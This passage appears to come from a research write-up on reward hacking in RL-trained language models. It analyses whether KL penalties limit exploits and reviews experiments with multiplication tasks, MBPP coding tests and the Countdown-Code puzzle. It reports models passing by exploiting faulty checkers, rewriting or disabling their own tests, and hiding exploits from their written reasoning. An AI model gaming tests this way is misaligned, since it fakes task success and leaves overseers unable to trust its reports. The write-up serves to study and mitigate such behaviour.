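The exponentials and Z cancel, which removes the coefficient β. They also cancel when all the exploits on a problem are taken together. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe the optimum as a filter. Training moves probability from rejected answers to accepted ones without changing the proportions among the accepted answers, so exploits make up the same share of accepted answers in the trained policy as in the reference policy.

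Suppose the reference policy answers correctly 30 percent of the time, uses an exploit 10 percent of the time, and fails the rest of the time.

| Policy | Correct | Exploit | Rejected | Exploits among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 25% |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 25% |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 25% |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | under 0.001 | 25% |

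A stronger penalty makes the exploit and correct answers less common in the same proportion. No coefficient brings the exploit below its starting probability of 0.10. Reversing the divergence so that the reference policy comes first does not help, because the optimum still multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor.

The result holds for each problem separately, but a rate pooled over many problems can still change. Suppose the reference policy solves an easy problem 80 percent of the time with no exploits, and has a 5 percent chance of a correct answer and a 5 percent chance of an exploit on a hard one. Exploits start at 5.6 percent of all accepted answers. They rise to 25 percent once the trained model gets nearly every answer accepted, although the ratio of exploits to correct answers on each problem is unchanged. With β = 1, the pooled figure is about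 10 percent. An experimenter who compared only pooled rates would credit the penalty with suppressing exploits, when it had only limited how often the model's answers to hard problems were accepted.

### Why closeness cannot single out exploits

Moya and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that training arrives at the optimum. If training starts at the reference policy and follows the exact gradient, the total probability of exploits can change by at most

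√( (1 − a) / (2β) )

where a is the share of answers that the checker accepted at the start. This limits the size of the change but not its direction. It is also loose. With a = 0.5, a designer would need a coefficient of 25 to guarantee a change of no more than 10 percentage points, and at coefficients of 0.25 or less the bound permits any change at all.

They also make a more general argument, using two versions of a task in which the checker accepts the same two answers, A and B. Only A is correct in the first version, and only B in the second. The prompts, rewards and updates are identical, so a training method that relies on them will make the same answer rarer in both versions, including the one where that answer is correct. A KL penalty compares the policy with the reference and uses no information about which accepted answers are correct, so it cannot guarantee fewer exploits without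 risking fewer correct answers. The same objection applies to gradient regularization, which did better than the KL penalty in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments with judges.

This rules out a guarantee, but the penalty can still work on a particular task. If a pretrained model is much more likely to produce correct answers than exploits, keeping the trained policy close to it preserves that tendency. The penalty therefore protects against exploits only as well as the reference policy avoids them on that task.

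### Exploits accepted on few or many problems

In practice, training changes one network that handles every problem, often with little or no penalty. Li and colleagues measured how far this departs from inheritance in a small experiment, where the task is to multiply two numbers from 2 to 9, which gives 64 problems. Answers are two-digit strings from 00 to 99, so the researchers could calculate the probability of every answer to every problem instead of estimating it from samples. The policy is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with about 100,000 parameters.

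For each problem, the checker accepted the correct product and one designated wrong string. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong string, from one to all 64. Every version of the checker accepted one error per problem, so an audit that counted errors would have rated them all the same. Supervised training had included a small share of these strings so that the starting model would sometimes produce them. That model answered correctly 44 percent of the time, and the designated wrong string made up 12.8 percent of its accepted answers on the average problem.

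The table shows how that 12.8 percent changed, in percentage points, during reinforcement learning without a penalty. Every cell would be zero if the percentage were inherited exactly. Adam is a widely used method for updating a network. The first row uses the learning rate that the researchers chose with their selection rule.

| Training method | Exploit accepted on 1 problem | Exploit accepted on all 64 |
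|---|---|---|
| Adam | −10.4 | +2.8 |
| Adam, learning rate of 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| GRPO | −10.3 | +66.3 |
| Plain gradient descent | −7.7 | +86.7 |

The explanation lies in how an update on one problem affects the others. Training compares an answer's reward with the average reward on that problem, which is the pass rate V. Where the checker accepts the string 37, training pushes it up in proportion to 1 − V. Where the checker rejects it, training pushes it down in proportion to V. In a shared network, a push on one problem tends to carry over to the same string on other problems. If a fraction u of the problems accept the string, and the model is equally likely to produce it on all of them, the pushes add up to something proportional to

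u · (1 − V) − (1 − u) · V = u − V

Training makes a string more likely if the checker accepts it on more problems than the model currently passes, and less likely if the checker accepts it on fewer. If the checker accepts 37 on only one of 64 problems, training on the other 63 makes that answer less likely, but no problem has this effect if it accepts 37 on all 64. This effect across problems is much weaker for correct answers, which mostly differ from problem to problem. The threshold rises as the model improves, so an exploit can spread early in training and fade later.

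Li and colleagues tested this explanation by giving each problem its own copy of the network, so that an update on one problem could not affect the others. The number of problems sharing the exploit then made almost no difference. When the checker accepted the wrong string on every problem, exploitation by the separate copies fell by 9 points over training, and their final accuracy was 95.9 percent.

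The formula indicates only the direction of change. Real models produce a given wrong answer more often on some problems than on others, and the effect depends on how much of that answer's probability falls on problems where it is accepted. The formula also omits other kinds of carry-over, which were about as large. The outcome also depended on the learning rate. With Adam at the two highest rates, even the exploit accepted on a single problem became more common. In the first row of the table, the ten repetitions with the universal exploit ended with exploitation rates from 2 to 56 percent, and their median was slightly below the starting level.

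The digit-replacement experiment fits the pattern, though. Its starting model learned from equal numbers of correct answers and copied hints. If the trained model had only inherited that mix, about half of its accepted answers would have been correct, but only 2.2 percent were. Copying the hint works on every prompt, so a shared network should amplify it.

### Adding the penalty

Li and colleagues then added a policy-first penalty and raised its coefficient in steps. As the theory predicts, the penalty pulled the model back toward the starting mixture. This did harm in the case of the exploit accepted on one problem, which training without the penalty had nearly eliminated. At a coefficient of 0.3, the exploit was back at its starting rate and accuracy had fallen from 0.978 to 0.821. Exploits made up about 13 percent of accepted answers, which limited accuracy to about 87 percent. The restored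 exploit therefore caused roughly two-thirds of the loss, and answers that the checker rejected caused the rest.

By the same reasoning, the penalty should help with an exploit that training amplifies. The experiment could not test this well because the researchers varied the coefficient only at the lower Adam learning rate, where the universal exploit had grown by less than 3 points on average. Varying it at the higher rate or with GRPO, where the exploit grew by 60 points or more, would be more informative. A coefficient of 0.3 is also much larger than the values of 0.05 and below that developers of reasoning models typically report, and weaker penalties would restore less of the original mixture.

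The result may not carry over to large language models. The network is tiny, and the researchers planted the exploits. Errors also count as shared here only when they are identical two-digit strings, whereas a language model can repeat the same kind of mistake in many different words.

Few studies of larger models vary the penalty and hold everything else fixed. The UK AI Security Institute reported in June 2026 that language models trained with a KL penalty still learned to exploit coding tests, and disclosed this less often in their written reasoning than models trained without one. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six penalty coefficients on a model with half a billion parameters, but measured the variety and correctness of answers, not exploits. At 0.3, the penalty preserved both on a meal-planning task. On a mathematics task, the model found a correct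 answer within eight tries 21 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for a method that rehearsed past solutions.

### Natural errors in coding tests

Experiments with planted flaws do not show how models respond to the errors in ordinary test suites. Zhang trained three language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, two of them specialized for coding, on 250 MBPP exercises. The reward came from either the original tests or the extended ones, with no KL penalty. Even so, the share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests did not clearly rise in any model. In the main model it went from 14.5 percent early in training to 15.2 percent late, a change well within the margin of error. It stayed flat in a second model and fell slightly in the third.

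Most of the wrong programs seem to repeat mistakes the models already made before training, even though no penalty held the models near their starting point. Zhang sampled the untrained models on 11 exercises that kept producing wrong programs, and kept only the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. On 9 of the 11, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these programs as it was after training. Training changed how often such outputs appeared among accepted programs, but not the kind of mistake.

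This is a mild test, however, because training raised performance on new MBPP exercises by only 2 to 3 points over 400 steps. The models did not move far, and a policy that barely moves will keep its old mixture whether or not the theory is correct. The extended tests are also imperfect. When Zhang audited all 2,821 suspect programs from the main model, about 48 percent were actually wrong, and the others had failed for reasons such as faulty tests or time limits. The results also do not quite match those of Li and colleagues, who point out that errors specific to one exercise should have become rarer, as in their own experiment, instead of staying level.

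### Changing the starting data or the reward

If a model inherits its exploits, the places to intervene are the starting policy and the reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested both. In its arithmetic puzzle, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model submits a file with its solution and another with the test that checks it, so it can pass by rewriting the test. A separate calculation, hidden from training, shows whether it solved the puzzle.

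The researchers first trained models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed, including the 1.2 percent that did so by cheating. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on this data almost never cheated at first, but after reinforcement learning it cheated on 96 percent of puzzles. Without the o4-mini data, the same model did not learn to cheat. In another experiment with three smaller models, a higher share of cheating examples made all three cheat earlier and two of them cheat more.

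The starting data also influenced the method of cheating. The 7-billion-parameter model almost always disabled the test, while a smaller Qwen model that discovered cheating without the o4-mini data always changed the puzzle's target. As with the copied hint, one trick worked on every problem, and the larger model solved a smaller share of puzzles as its cheating spread. Inheritance from the starting data alone does not explain that drop, because an ideal filter never makes a correct answer less likely.

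The paper did not test a KL penalty as a remedy, and its listed settings do not include a penalty coefficient. The remedies it did test on the 7-billion-parameter model all reduced cheating to below 20 percent, but they differed in their effect on honest work:

| Remedy | Effect on solving puzzles |
|---|---|
| Instructions not to tamper with the test | Fell to zero with strict wording, to about 40 percent with milder wording |
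| Instructions to cheat during training, removed afterward | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Smaller reward for detected cheating | Recovered and kept improving |
| Removing cheating examples from the starting data | Reached about 78 percent, the best result |

Removing the examples changes the reference policy, which, according to the inheritance formula, is the only way to lower the exploit's share while the rewards stay tied. The choice of starting model may also have determined whether the Minecraft agents learned the crafting exploit. Removing the examples is not a complete defense, since two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues tested learned to cheat without them.

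Deducting reward for detected cheating breaks the tie between the exploit and a correct answer. If the exploit earns 1 − d while a correct answer earns 1, the odds of the exploit at the optimum fall by a factor of exp(d/β). With d = 0.5, that factor is about 150 when β = 0.1 but only 1.6 when β = 1, because a stronger KL penalty keeps the odds closer to those of the pretrained policy. The deduction also requires detecting the exploit. Here, comparing the files before and after was enough, but that comparison would not catch a wrong program that passes three weak tests without cheating.

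Repairing the checker also works, provided the repair targets the right errors. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that each removed one accepted wrong answer per problem. One removed a single string accepted on all 64 problems, and the other removed 64 different strings, each accepted on one problem. At the higher learning rate, the model was 38 points more accurate with the first repair than with the second, although the checker passed at least 97 percent of its answers in both cases.
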